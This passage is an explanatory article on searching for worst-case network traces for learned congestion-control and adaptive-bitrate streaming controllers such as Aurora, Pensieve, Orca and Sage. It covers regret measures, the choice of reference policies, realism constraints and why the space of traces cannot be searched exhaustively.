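# Finding worst-case network conditions for learned congestion-control and video-streaming controllers

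## How learned congestion and streaming controllers work

Congestion control determines how fast a computer sends data over a network path. Adaptive bitrate streaming (ABR) chooses, every few seconds, the quality of the next piece of a video as the viewer's connection changes. In both, a program called the controller makes these decisions repeatedly with incomplete information about the network. Engineers wrote these controllers by hand for decades. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained neural networks for the job by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to improve a numerical score. These learned controllers often beat the hand-written ones in published tests.

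Those tests mostly report averages. A controller with a good average can still do badly on a particular trace (a time series of network conditions such as bandwidth, delay and loss). Some researchers have built programs that search for such traces, and others have tried to prove that no such trace exists for a given controller. Both efforts depend on how the controller and the network affect each other.

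### Choosing a sending rate

An internet path usually crosses several links, and the slowest, called the bottleneck, limits the path's throughput. Packets queue in a buffer in front of the bottleneck. The receiver returns an acknowledgement for each packet that arrives, and the time between sending a packet and getting its acknowledgement is the round-trip time (RTT). Many senders control how much they send with a congestion window, the maximum number of unacknowledged packets they allow in flight.

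A bottleneck link of 12 megabits per second (Mbps) carries 1,000 packets of 1,500 bytes each second. If the RTT on an empty path is 40 milliseconds, a window of 40 packets is just enough to keep the link busy. A window of 20 leaves half the capacity unused, while a window of 60 gains no throughput because the extra 20 packets wait in the queue and add 20 milliseconds to every round trip. If the buffer has room for 40 packets, a window above 80 overfills it and the router discards the excess. If the capacity falls to 3 Mbps while 60 packets are in flight, the path itself holds only 10 of them. The other 50 overflow the buffer, and a packet at the back of the queue waits 160 milliseconds.

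Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* that the sender typically doesn't know the link's bandwidth, the size of the buffer or the number of competing connections. It must infer them from acknowledgements. The inference can go wrong because packets are also lost for reasons unrelated to congestion, for example when a phone moves between base stations. When Jay and colleagues ran Cubic, the default controller in Linux, on a 30 Mbps link that dropped 1% of packets at random, it cut its rate at each loss and left capacity unused.

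Aurora, a learned congestion controller, divides time into short intervals and holds the sending rate fixed within each one. From the acknowledgements it computes three statistics: how fast latency is rising or falling, the ratio of current latency to the lowest seen on the connection, and the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged. A small neural network takes a short history of these statistics and outputs a number *a*. If *a* is positive, the new rate is the old rate times (1 + 0.025*a*); if it is negative, the new rate is the old rate divided by (1 − 0.025*a*). Aurora runs in a closed loop because its actions change the network state that it observes next. A higher rate may lengthen the queue or cause losses, so the next statistics reflect both changes in the link and the sender's last few choices. A jump in latency may mean that capacity has fallen or that Aurora itself has just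 sped up.

### Choosing a video bitrate

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates, called the bitrate ladder. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) introduced the learned ABR controller Pensieve and tested it on a 193-second video split into 48 chunks, with a ladder of 300, 750, 1,200, 1,850, 2,850 and 4,300 kilobits per second (kbps). Downloaded chunks wait in a playback buffer, which drains by one second of video for each second of playback. If the buffer runs empty, the picture stalls until the next chunk has fully downloaded.

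Mao and colleagues scored a session by its quality of experience (QoE). In the simplest of their three versions,

QoE = Σ Rₙ − 4.3 Σ Tₙ − Σ |Rₙ₊₁ − Rₙ|,

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk *n* in Mbps and Tₙ is the stall, in seconds, that its download causes. One second of stalling thus cancels one chunk at the top bitrate, and every change of quality costs its own size.

Suppose the buffer holds 6 seconds of video, the last chunk was encoded at 1,200 kbps and the connection delivers 2 Mbps. A four-second chunk at 4,300 kbps contains 17.2 megabits and takes 8.6 seconds to download, so playback stalls for 2.6 seconds. The chunk earns 4.3 points but loses about 11.2 for the stall and 3.1 for the jump in quality. Another chunk at 1,200 kbps takes 2.4 seconds to download, earns 1.2 points and leaves 7.6 seconds in the buffer. At 10 Mbps the larger chunk would have been the right choice, but the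 controller has to choose a chunk before it can measure how fast that chunk will download.

Pensieve chooses the bitrate of the next chunk after each download. Its inputs are the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at each bitrate, the buffer level, the last bitrate and the number of chunks left. Its output is a probability for each available bitrate. The chosen chunk raises or lowers the buffer level. Because larger chunks take longer to arrive, the choice also determines when the next download starts, and therefore the network conditions it gets.

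The controller can alter the throughput it measures. When its buffer is full, the player pauses downloading, and the transport protocol may then restart slowly, so small chunks finish before the transfer reaches full speed. On an emulated 6 Mbps link, Mao and colleagues measured lower throughput for players that fetched low-bitrate chunks. Their training simulator omits this effect, which is accurate only if the video server has the slow restart turned off.

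### Training by reinforcement learning

A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, and in these controllers a neural network computes it. At each step *t*, the policy observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward rₜ. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights to maximise the expected sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Pensieve's reward is each chunk's contribution to QoE. Aurora's is 10 × throughput − 1,000 × latency − 2,000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent.

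Training has to count future rewards as well as immediate ones, because a sender that overfills a queue gets lower rewards later. When Jay and colleagues set the discount factor γ to zero, so that only the immediate reward counted, Aurora failed to learn a useful policy. It learned quickly with γ set to 0.99, the value Pensieve also uses.

Training runs the policy many times and makes actions more likely if they led to a higher total reward than the policy's average. Live traffic doesn't readily supply enough experience for this, so Pensieve and Aurora were both trained in simulation. Pensieve's simulator can get through 100 hours of video downloads in 10 minutes, and a complete training run takes about four hours. Aurora's simulator models a single sender on links whose properties stay constant during each simulated run.

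The expectation in the objective is an average over the traces the simulator presents, so a trace that occurs once in ten thousand runs has almost no influence on the weights, and a trace that never occurs has no influence at all.

### The other controllers

Cubic, Vegas and BBR are hand-written congestion controllers. Cubic treats packet loss as the sign of congestion, enlarging its window until packets are lost and then shrinking it. This makes it simple and robust, but *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) notes in its survey of the field that such controllers often keep a standing queue and so a high delay. Vegas reacts earlier. It compares expected and actual throughput and slows down when the difference suggests a growing queue, which keeps delay low but makes it sensitive to noisy measurements. BBR estimates the bottleneck's bandwidth and the minimum RTT and uses them to set its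 sending rate, without responding directly to each loss.

Orca puts a learned policy on top of Cubic. Cubic adjusts the window continuously, and at regular intervals a neural network multiplies Cubic's window by 2²ᵃ, where *a* lies between −1 and 1. It can therefore shrink the window to a quarter or enlarge it fourfold. Canopy, which Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) presented under the earlier name *C3*, keeps Orca's design but changes its training. At each step, a verifier checks how far the policy is from provably satisfying a stated property, and the result enters the reward.

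Sage learns a new policy offline from recorded data on how a range of hand-written congestion controllers behaved. Its inputs are the most elaborate of the group. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) lists 69 of them, mostly averages, minima and maxima of RTT, delivery rate, loss and data in flight over short, medium and long windows. Sage has 10 milliseconds to make each decision.

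Two hand-written streaming controllers serve as the usual comparisons for Pensieve. Buffer-based ABR ignores throughput forecasts and picks the bitrate from the buffer level alone; in the version that Mao and colleagues tested, it tries to keep at least 5 seconds in the buffer and takes the highest bitrate once the buffer exceeds 15. RobustMPC plans ahead. It forecasts throughput from the last five chunks, lowers the forecast according to its largest recent error, and chooses the bitrate that begins the best plan for the next five chunks. (MPC stands for model predictive control, and the plain version omits the cautious correction.)

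### Recorded traces and what they leave out

A fair comparison requires running each controller under the same network conditions, which the live internet does not offer. Researchers therefore record the bandwidth of real connections and replay these recordings, called traces. A simulator applies a trace to a simplified model of the network, while an emulator runs real protocol code over an artificial link that follows the trace. Most of this work uses the emulator Mahimahi. Real packets pass through its link and form a queue when the controller sends too fast. Chen and colleagues test real congestion controllers in Mahimahi with a fixed link delay of 10 milliseconds and a buffer of twice the bandwidth-delay product, the amount of data that fills the path without queueing. The trace sets the link's capacity at each moment, but queueing delay and much of the loss still depend on the controller.

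Mao and colleagues evaluated Pensieve with network recordings from two public collections, one from American broadband lines and one from Norwegian mobile connections. They kept only recordings with average throughput below 6 Mbps and minimum throughput above 0.2 Mbps, to exclude cases where the top bitrate is always right or where the network cannot support any bitrate for long. On the held-out recordings, Pensieve's average QoE was 12% to 25% higher than that of the best existing controller, and within 9.6% to 14.3% of that of a planner given all future throughput in advance.

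The filter is sensible for comparing averages, but it removes extreme conditions from both training and testing. Averaging also hides failures on the traces that remain. If a controller matches the planner on 999 equally weighted traces and scores zero on one more, its average is only 0.1% below the planner's.

Yang and colleagues observed such failures when they ran Orca on hand-built traces with frequent, controlled changes in bandwidth. About 17 seconds into one trace, queueing delay was low and Cubic proposed windows above 100 packets, but Orca's neural network kept cutting the window to below 50, leaving the link underused for a prolonged period. On another trace, Orca did reasonably well until they added random noise of at most 5% to the delay it observed, after which it left much of the capacity idle. They attribute both failures to states that Orca had not encountered while training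 on a finite set of traces.

The range of conditions a controller was trained on does not reliably predict where it will perform poorly. Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on links of 1.2 to 6 Mbps, but it still used nearly all the capacity at 128 Mbps. It performed poorly on a link with 1 millisecond of latency because packet processing in the emulator added noise of about the same size. The training simulator did not include this noise.

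### The Puffer trial

Researchers used Puffer, a public Stanford University website that streamed live television, to test ABR controllers on real viewers. In *Learning in situ* (2020), Yan, Ayers and colleagues randomly assigned each viewing session to a controller without telling the viewer which one. Their main experiment covered about eight months of 2019, 637,189 streams and 13.1 years of video. They compared Pensieve, buffer-based control and the two planners with their own design, Fugu, which keeps the hand-written planner and uses a neural network only to predict how long each chunk will take to arrive. They measured picture quality with SSIM, which scores how similar an image is to the original.

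| Controller | Time stalled | Mean picture quality (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Buffer-based | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve stalled slightly less than buffer-based control but delivered worse picture quality. The difference in stalling is within the statistical uncertainty, because the 95% confidence interval on each stall figure extended 13% to 21% to either side, even with more than two years of video per controller. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference in picture quality may come from the set-up, because Pensieve maximises bitrate while the other controllers received the SSIM of every available chunk.

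"Learning in situ: a randomized experiment in video streaming" compared controllers' performance in emulation with their performance for real viewers. It replayed recordings of American broadband connections through Mahimahi to the same controllers, and their ranking differed from the one with real viewers. A copy of Fugu trained in the emulator did far worse with real viewers than every other controller, including the Fugu trained on Puffer's own traffic.

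In early 2020, Yan and colleagues retrained Pensieve on more representative data, throughput traces from actual Puffer sessions. In a month-long comparison, the retrained version did better than the original but still significantly worse than buffer-based control. Even throughput traces from the right network omit relevant information, including changes in RTT, competing traffic and how throughput depends on chunk size.

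Only 4% of the streams in the main experiment stalled, and paths slower than 6 Mbps accounted for 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls. Testing a controller on recordings with too few of these slow paths can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of its stalling, even if the recordings represent most viewers' connections well.

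## Measuring a failure against what was achievable

Searching for the trace with the lowest score leads to nearly dead links, where every algorithm fails and an engineer finds nothing to fix. For example, a four-second chunk at 300 kbps, Pensieve's lowest bitrate, takes 20 minutes to arrive over a 0.001 Mbps link. At a penalty of 4.3 points per second of stalling, that chunk alone lowers the score by more than 5,000 points, whichever controller requested it.

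Congestion control has the same problem, because an adversary (the search program that proposes traces) could choose zero throughput or 100% packet loss, as Ahmed, Sentosa and colleagues (2026) note in *AdvNet*. Their system, which tests the congestion controllers in Linux, instead rewards the adversary for the difference between a reference and the controller. Gilad, Jay and colleagues (2019), in *Robustifying network protocols with adversarial examples*, had already described the failures worth finding as those where good performance "is feasible to attain". Hè and colleagues list both systems among those that minimise raw reward, but that doesn't match AdvNet's scoring, and Ahmed and colleagues say the 2019 work measured deviation from a model of optimal performance.

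### The gap

Hè and colleagues built REGUARD, a system that searches for a controller's worst traces and then adds corrective rules. They define the gap, which they call regret, as

R(e) = J(π*ₑ; e) − J(π; e).

Here *e* is a trace, a sequence in which uₜ describes the network conditions at step *t*. For Pensieve those conditions are bandwidth alone, while for Sage they can include loss and delay. The controller under test is π, with its weights frozen. J(π; e) is the average total reward that π collects on *e*. An average is needed because Pensieve draws its bitrate from a probability distribution and an emulator's timing varies between runs. The tester also picks a set Π of reference policies, and π*ₑ is the one with the highest J on *e*, which may differ between traces. If π beats every policy in Π, the gap J(π*ₑ; e) − J(π; e) is negative.

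Suppose a link has run at 0.6 Mbps for several chunks. The buffer holds 2 seconds of video, chunks last 4 seconds and the last bitrate was 300 kbps. Pensieve's QoE formula gives these scores:

| Choice | Download time | Stall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kbps | 2 s | 0 s | 0.3 − 0 − 0 = 0.3 |
| 1,200 kbps | 8 s | 6 s | 1.2 − 25.8 − 0.9 = −25.5 |

If the controller picks 1,200 kbps and the reference picks 300, the gap on this chunk is 25.8. Either choice leaves 4 seconds in the buffer, so the stall gained the controller no extra buffer. Its recent throughput measurements all indicated 0.6 Mbps, so it also had the information it needed to choose better.

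Hè and colleagues argue that when a trace is bad for every policy, both scores are low and the gap stays small. This holds for scores with a limited range, but Pensieve's score has no lower bound. At 0.001 Mbps, the same two choices take 20 and 80 minutes to download, and the gap grows from 25.8 to 15,480. Subtracting the reference score removes the unavoidable loss, but the remaining gap still grows as bandwidth approaches zero. REGUARD's traces include links this slow. On one, Pensieve requested 4,300 kbps where the reference requested 300 kbps, a gap of 68,800 points by the same arithmetic.

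REGUARD adds to the effect by assigning one bandwidth to each chunk in its streaming traces, so a dip lasts until the chunk arrives, however large it is. In a recording indexed by time, a ten-second dip ends after ten seconds regardless of the chunk's size.

For congestion control, Hè and colleagues run Sage and its references in separate emulator instances, each with its own queue and connection history. REGUARD changes all the links at the same step and aborts a step if the instances fall out of sync, so every program runs under the same link conditions.

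Ahmed and colleagues report a relative gap. When higher scores are better, they divide the difference between the reference's score and the controller's by the larger of the two, so a value of 0.8 means the controller achieved a fifth of the reference's throughput. This makes fast and slow links comparable, but it works only for positive scores and would give 86 for the chunk in the table.

### Four references

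The size of a gap depends heavily on the reference it is measured against. The table below uses invented figures for a controller that averages 8 Mbps on one trace.

| Reference | Its throughput | Gap | What "avoidable" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link capacity | 20 Mbps | 12 | The link had room for the traffic |
| One rival, Cubic | 7 Mbps | −1 | Cubic would have done better |
| Best of Cubic, BBR and NewReno | 14 Mbps | 6 | At least one existing program would have done better |
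| A planner that knows future bandwidth | 19 Mbps | 11 | A sender that knew the trace in advance would have done better |

Link capacity is easy to compute and sets an upper limit on throughput, but no sender can match it on a changing link. If capacity jumps from 10 to 100 Mbps, the sender learns of the change only from later acknowledgements. Ahmed and colleagues accept that TCP can't use the new capacity at once, but they still search for large gaps between throughput and capacity because extremely low throughput can point to a bug. Comparing throughput with capacity also ignores delay, and a sender can reach full throughput by keeping a long queue.

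Comparing a controller with a rival algorithm avoids setting an impossible standard, because the rival's performance is, as Ahmed and colleagues put it, "feasible by definition". The rival can be an earlier version of the same program, which makes the search a regression test. For multipath TCP, which spreads one connection over several paths, Ahmed and colleagues use the same protocol restricted to a single path, because a second path should never make performance worse. Genet, a system that generates training traces for learned controllers, uses RobustMPC as the rival for streaming and BBR for congestion control.

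But a gap measured against a single rival disappears wherever the rival fails too. When Ahmed and colleagues tested BBR with throughput and delay weighted equally, only 6 of its 16 rivals led the search to a large gap. The other ten results could easily have been mistaken for evidence that BBR was robust. The rival may also have a different purpose from the controller being tested. For example, TCP LP is a hand-written controller for background transfers that is designed to give way to other traffic, so part of its throughput gap to Cubic is intended.

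Hè and colleagues therefore use a portfolio of controllers as the reference for Sage. They run Cubic, BBR and NewReno (an older controller that responds to packet loss) on each trace and keep the best score. They reason that decades of research have produced algorithms that do well in different conditions, so the best score on each trace should be close to the true optimum. Adding a controller to the portfolio never lowers the reference, but the measured gap between Sage and the reference is still too small on traces where every controller in the portfolio performs poorly.

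A portfolio also benefits from some hindsight, because the tester picks the winner after the run, even though each member makes its decisions without knowing the future. Suppose BBR does best on traces with random loss and Cubic does best on traces where loss comes from a full buffer. A new connection can't tell at first which kind of path it has, so a single program may be unable to match the winner on both. With three members, the advantage of hindsight is probably modest. If the portfolio held a program for every possible sequence of actions, its best member would do as well as the planner that knows the future.

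### The value of foresight

REGUARD's reference for Pensieve is a planner that is given the buffer level and the actual bandwidths of the next K chunks. It tries all 6ᴷ bitrate sequences and keeps the one with the highest QoE. Five chunks have 7,776 possible sequences, whereas a whole 48-chunk video has about 2 × 10³⁷. At one point, Hè and colleagues also list buffer-based control and RobustMPC in Pensieve's portfolio, but that list includes the planner too, so the reference uses future bandwidths under either description.

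Pensieve chooses bitrates using only past measurements. Suppose the link has run steadily at 3 Mbps, the buffer holds 4 seconds of video and the last bitrate was 1,200 kbps. Pensieve requests another chunk at 1,200 kbps, and at that moment the link falls to 0.6 Mbps. The download takes 8 seconds, playback stalls for 4 and the chunk scores −16.0. The planner, which is given the drop in advance, requests 300 kbps, avoids the stall and scores −0.6, a gap of 15.4.

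Pensieve may have made no mistake here. If the link had stayed at 3 Mbps, 1,200 kbps would have scored 1.2, and no other bitrate would have scored higher on that chunk. For this chunk alone, 1,200 kbps has the best expected score as long as the chance of such a drop is below about 7%. The same bitrate was an error in the earlier example because the measurements already showed that the link was slow. Comparing the controller with a planner that has foresight counts both choices against it.

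The gap to the planner is the sum of two parts:

planner − controller = (planner − best controller without foresight) + (best controller without foresight − controller).

Better design can reduce only the part of a controller's shortfall that doesn't come from lacking knowledge of the future. Ban's reading notes on the Pensieve paper, *[YixuanBan Notes]Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, report that Pensieve's average QoE was within 0.2% of an online optimum, which decides as the session goes along, and within 9.1% of an offline optimum, which knows everything beforehand. On average, then, nearly all of Pensieve's shortfall against the offline optimum came from not knowing the future.

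Those figures are averages and don't carry over to the traces an adversary finds. An adversary rewarded for the gap between the controller and a planner that knows future bandwidth has a reason to produce drops that can't be predicted from the history, since these hurt the controller but not the planner. Long spells of scarce bandwidth are different, because the controller can detect them from its own measurements after a few chunks. Hè and colleagues report that Pensieve kept requesting high bitrates in such spells even after several recent throughput samples had collapsed, which looks like a real defect. Their total gap doesn't show how much comes from unpredictable drops and how much from this apparent defect. Running RobustMPC on the same traces and reporting its score separately would help, because RobustMPC doesn't know future bandwidth either, so that knowledge couldn't explain any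 lead it had over Pensieve.

The foresight part is also hard to define for a single trace, because some controller without foresight would make every right choice on that trace by luck. "The best controller without foresight" is therefore meaningful only over a range of possible traces with stated probabilities, and a worst-case search does not use such probabilities.

### Which traces to admit

The feasible set contains the traces that the tester accepts as realistic. Hè and colleagues define it by a list of constraints that the network operator supplies. Their examples include a cap on bandwidth, a limit on how fast capacity changes and a packet loss rate of at most 0.01%. On a link that carries 1,000 packets a second, that loss limit allows one lost packet every ten seconds on average. It would exclude the link with 1% random loss on which Jay and colleagues saw Cubic leave capacity unused.

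Searching over traces also keeps the controller's observations physically consistent. Hè and colleagues contrast this with attacks that alter Sage's 69 inputs directly. Such an attack can combine readings of full utilisation and heavy loss on an uncongested link, which no real queue could produce. Chen and colleagues do directly shift the minimum RTT that a controller observes in some tests with CCLab, their adversarial testing system. They regard shifts of 5% as realistic measurement noise and use shifts of up to 50% as a stress test, without claiming that errors that large occur in practice.

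Chen and colleagues' other tests change the link's bandwidth, and they show why limiting the adversary to a range of values isn't enough. In the first version, the adversary could set any bandwidth from 1 to 96 Mbps at each step, and it learned to jump from one extreme to the other and straight back. Utilisation fell and queues grew, but Chen and colleagues concluded that such traces force bad performance trivially and offer little insight. The choice of reference also matters here. CCLab measures utilisation, the share of capacity that a controller uses, and no controller can follow capacity that changes again before the acknowledgements return. A rival controller would probably have failed on the same trace too, so the gap between the two would have been small.

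Chen and colleagues then added a smoothness budget. With bₜ as the bandwidth at step *t*, they require

Sₜ = (1/k) Σ |bᵢ − bᵢ₋₁| ≤ δ,

where the sum covers the last *k* steps. The average change per step within this window may not exceed δ, which they set to 48 Mbps in their main tests. A trace that alternates between 1 and 96 Mbps changes by 95 at every step and breaks the rule. One that alternates between 24 and 72 Mbps satisfies it. If the window has an even number of steps, so does a trace that jumps across the whole range at every second step. The budget excludes the most extreme behaviour and still permits very unsteady links.

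Chen and colleagues drew CCLab's ten comparison traces at random, within the same range and budget as the adversary's traces, and ran each controller three times on each. This separates the effect of the adversary's choices from the effect of an unsteady link, but neither kind of trace is necessarily typical of real networks.

AdvNet limits the speed of change differently, by building each trace from intervals that last between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. Each interval has a bandwidth between 1 and 100 Mbps and a latency between 5 and 100 milliseconds. Consecutive intervals can differ as much as these bounds allow, but conditions hold for at least half a second, which gives the sender time to respond if the queue is short. Some of the changes are still odd. If latency falls abruptly, later packets can overtake earlier ones, and a sequence of this kind led Ahmed and colleagues to a bug in the Linux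 kernel.

They defend such tests by arguing that damaging conditions are worth finding whether or not similar ones currently occur in deployment, because transport protocols have to work almost everywhere. This argument is persuasive for finding bugs, since the programmer can trace the fault and decide whether to repair it, but it is weaker for claims about how badly a controller can do in practice. Allowing a wider range of network conditions can raise the largest gap but never lower it, so a worst-case figure means little without the limits on those conditions. When Mao and colleagues tested Pensieve, for instance, they excluded recordings whose throughput fell to 0.2 Mbps or below, and REGUARD's lowest bandwidth is 200 times lower than that.

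### Trading utilisation for delay

A congestion controller can reduce delay by sending less, so a fall in utilisation may be a failure or a more cautious trade-off between utilisation and delay. Chen and colleagues met this problem with their first adversary, whose reward was the negative of the one Orca and Canopy use in training, which combines throughput, loss and delay in one number. The adversary mainly raised queueing delay for Orca and Canopy, but it reduced both utilisation and queueing delay for BBR and Vegas. The results didn't show which controller's performance had worsened most, or whether BBR and Vegas had performed worse at all.

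The effect of random noise was also ambiguous. When Chen and colleagues randomly disturbed the minimum RTT that BBR observed, BBR's utilisation fell from 81.5% to 72.6% and its queueing delay fell by 16%. This change would hurt a file transfer but might help a video call.

Their repair makes utilisation the target and puts a floor under delay. The adversary's reward at each step is

−Uₜ, minus a penalty α if queueing delay is below τ.

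Uₜ is utilisation, and τ is the controller's average queueing delay without an adversary. For the bandwidth tests, τ comes from the random traces. The penalty applies only if both the latest delay and a short recent average (over five readings, for instance) are below τ, so one odd measurement doesn't trigger it. If utilisation has dropped and delay is no lower than before, the controller has done worse on one measure without doing better on the other.

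The floor is a penalty in the reward, so the adversary can still go below it. With shifts of up to 50% in the minimum RTT, Vegas lost about 10 percentage points of utilisation while its queueing delay fell by 6%, so a small part of that loss may still be a trade for lower delay. Chen and colleagues chose utilisation as the target because most TCP traffic consists of bulk transfers, for which delay matters less. A tester concerned with video calls would need to reverse the roles of utilisation and delay.

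Others put the trade-off into the score as fixed weights. Hè and colleagues score Sage at each step as 0.60 × delivery rate + 0.25 × (base RTT ÷ current RTT) − 0.15 × loss, with delivery rate and loss measured relative to capacity. Without loss, a controller that fills the link and doubles the RTT scores 0.725, while one that uses 80% of the link with no queue scores 0.73. These scores are nearly equal, but another operator might strongly prefer one of the two controllers. The score also leaves out fairness to competing connections. Ahmed and colleagues let the user set the weight on throughput and found that the ranking of Linux's controllers depended heavily on it. When they counted throughput alone, it was easy to find conditions where each rival beat Vegas, which slows down to keep delay low.

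CCLab's floor on delay shows whether a controller did worse than on random traces, but not whether it could have done better on the adversarial trace. Chen and colleagues partly address this by running the other controllers on each adversarial trace. On the trace built against Orca, Orca used 85.5% of capacity with 62 milliseconds of queueing delay, while Cubic used 95.4% with 51 milliseconds. Cubic did better on both measures, so Orca's loss was avoidable. On the trace built against Cubic, Cubic's utilisation was 7.7 points below its average on random traces. The best of the other controllers, a hand-written one called TCP Illinois, used only 3.4 points more capacity than Cubic, with slightly more delay, so more than half of Cubic's drop may reflect a difficult link.

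## Why the possible network conditions cannot all be tried

In principle, a tester could find a controller's largest gap by running it on every trace in the feasible set. The tester may also want to use the best possible sequence of actions on each trace as the reference, and could find it by trying every sequence. There are far too many traces and sequences to try them all. Video streaming has a shortcut for finding the best sequence of actions, but it doesn't work for searching the traces.

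### Counting traces

The limits that Ahmed and colleagues set for AdvNet allow 100 whole-number bandwidths and 96 whole-number delays in each interval. Those 9,600 combinations per interval give 9,600¹⁰, or about 6.6 × 10³⁹, possible traces of ten intervals. This count assumes fixed interval lengths and a fixed buffer size, but AdvNet varies both. The 9,501 possible buffer sizes alone raise the total to 6.3 × 10⁴³. The restriction to whole numbers comes from the Mahimahi emulator and does not apply to real links.

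Emulation runs in real time, so ten intervals of at least half a second take at least 5 seconds. Each run occupies three processor cores, one each for the emulator, the sender and the receiver. On the 30-core server that Ahmed and colleagues used, measurements became much noisier when more than eight runs shared the machine, so they stopped at eight. The server can therefore complete about 138,000 five-second runs a day. Running one controller once on each of the 6.6 × 10³⁹ traces would take about 1.3 × 10³² years. Every trace actually needs several runs, because the reference has to run too and small timing differences change the scores. AdvNet runs each program five times per trace and tests hundreds of traces in a search lasting an hour or two.

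Simulation is much faster than real time, but still too slow to try every network condition. At the speed that Mao and colleagues report for Pensieve's simulator, a 193-second session takes about a third of a second to simulate. REGUARD's streaming traces set one bandwidth for each of the 48 chunks, so 100 possible bandwidths give 100⁴⁸ = 10⁹⁶ traces. Even two possible bandwidths give 2⁴⁸, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁴, traces, which would take 2.9 million years to simulate.

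Each extra step multiplies the number of traces, so Hè and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in the length of the run. Stricter limits on what counts as realistic make the multiplier smaller, but the growth stays exponential. If bandwidth could only stay level, rise one notch or fall one notch between chunks, a session with a known starting bandwidth would still have 3⁴⁷, or about 2.7 × 10²², possible traces. Congestion control involves many more steps. Sage makes a decision every 10 milliseconds, so a link that could switch between just two speeds at each decision would have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible traces for one second.

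### Counting sequences of actions

Scoring a controller on one trace requires enumeration only when the reference is a planner that knows the future, because the planner has to find the best sequence of choices the controller could have made. Pensieve could have chosen any of 6⁴⁸ bitrate sequences on that trace. Sage has infinitely many possible sequences, because it can change its sending rate by any amount within a range. If the reference is a portfolio of existing controllers instead, the tester only has to run each one.

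REGUARD's planner avoids most of this work by trying only the sequences for the next K chunks, and Hè and colleagues keep K small. Planners of this kind commonly apply only the first bitrate of the best sequence, then move the window forward one chunk and plan again, as *Streaming Video over HTTP with Consistent Quality* (2014) describes for its own method. Mao and colleagues timed the same enumeration when they implemented RobustMPC, which runs it on predicted bandwidths, and found that five chunks took at most 27 milliseconds per decision. The other times in the table are that figure multiplied by six for each added chunk.

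| Chunks ahead (K) | Bitrate sequences | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 27 milliseconds |
| 8 | 1,679,616 | 5.8 seconds |
| 10 | 60,466,176 | 3.5 minutes |
| 48 | about 2 × 10³⁷ | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ years |

A planner with a short window doesn't account for the video left in the buffer when the window ends. Suppose the buffer holds 6 seconds, the last chunk was at 4,300 kbps, and the link will deliver 3 Mbps for the next chunk and 0.15 Mbps for the one after. A planner with a one-chunk window stays at 4,300 kbps and scores 4.3 on that chunk, which leaves 4.3 seconds in the buffer. The following chunk takes 8 seconds to arrive even at 300 kbps, so playback stalls for 3.7 seconds and the two chunks together score −15.5. A planner with a two-chunk window requests 1,200 kbps and then 300 kbps, avoids the stall and scores −2.5.

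A five-chunk planner makes the same mistake if the shortage starts at the sixth chunk or lasts longer than the window. Its choices are best for each window but may not be best for the whole session. The gap between planner and controller is then too small, and a controller that keeps more video in its buffer could beat the planner.

Mao and colleagues saw a similar failure in RobustMPC when they scored sessions with a formula that strongly favours high-definition video. The formula gave 12 points to a chunk at 1,850 kbps and only 3 to one at 1,200 kbps. Pensieve fetched chunks at 300 kbps until it had a large buffer, then jumped to 1,850 kbps and stayed there for nearly 80 seconds. RobustMPC, which plans five chunks ahead, kept a medium-sized buffer and requested bitrates below high definition. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the short planning window, but RobustMPC also relies on bandwidth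 forecasts, so a planner with the true bandwidths might have done somewhat better.

One remedy is to give the planner a target buffer level, as *Streaming Video over HTTP with Consistent Quality* does. This discourages it from using up the buffer by the end of the window, but the right target depends on bandwidths after the window.

### Planning a whole session without listing every sequence

A planner can use dynamic programming to cover the whole session without repeating work that different bitrate sequences share. If two sequences reach the same chunk at the same time with the same amount of video in the buffer, they have the same options from then on, so the planner can discard the one with the lower score so far.

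Spiteri, Urgaonkar and Sitaraman (2016) use this method in *BOLA* to evaluate their streaming controller of the same name. Their program fills in a table r(n, t, b), the highest score so far for a session that finishes downloading chunk *n* at time *t* with *b* seconds in the buffer. To keep the table finite, the program measures time in small steps and rounds every download time down. Rounding down makes the network look slightly faster than it is, so the result is an upper bound on what any controller could achieve on the trace. They computed this bound for videos up to two hours long, or 2,400 three-second chunks, each available at ten bitrates. *BOLA360* (2023) applies the same approach to 360-degree video, where the viewer's head movements are also unknown.

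Pensieve's score, unlike BOLA's, penalizes changes in bitrate, so a table for Pensieve would also have to record the last bitrate. On REGUARD's streaming traces it could leave out the time, because each bandwidth belongs to a chunk rather than a moment. With buffer levels up to 60 seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, the table would have about 48 × 600 × 6 = 172,800 entries. Trying six bitrates from each takes about a million steps, which is trivial for a computer. A whole-session planner therefore doesn't have to search the 6⁴⁸ sequences one by one, which Hè and colleagues rightly call infeasible. Because of rounding, the planner's score might overstate the gap a little, but replaying the winning bitrates without rounding would give the score they actually achieve.

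The same trick is much less useful for traces. Two traces can be treated as one from some point on only if they have left both the network and the controller in the same state. Pensieve's input includes the throughput of the last eight chunks. With 100 possible bandwidths, those eight values have 10¹⁶ combinations, before counting download times and buffer levels. The state of a real congestion controller also includes the packets waiting in the queue and the timers and counters inside the operating system.

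### Coarse grids

A tester could try fewer values. If each half-second interval has one of two bandwidths and one of two delays, there are 4¹⁰ traces of ten intervals, about a million. The server described above could run a controller once on each in just over a week. With five bandwidths and five delays, there are 25¹⁰ traces, about 9.5 × 10¹³, and running the controller on all of them would take 1.9 million years.

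The affordable grid leaves wide spaces between its points. Results on the grid apply to those spaces only if the gap R changes slowly from one trace to the next. In mathematical terms, there has to be a known constant L such that

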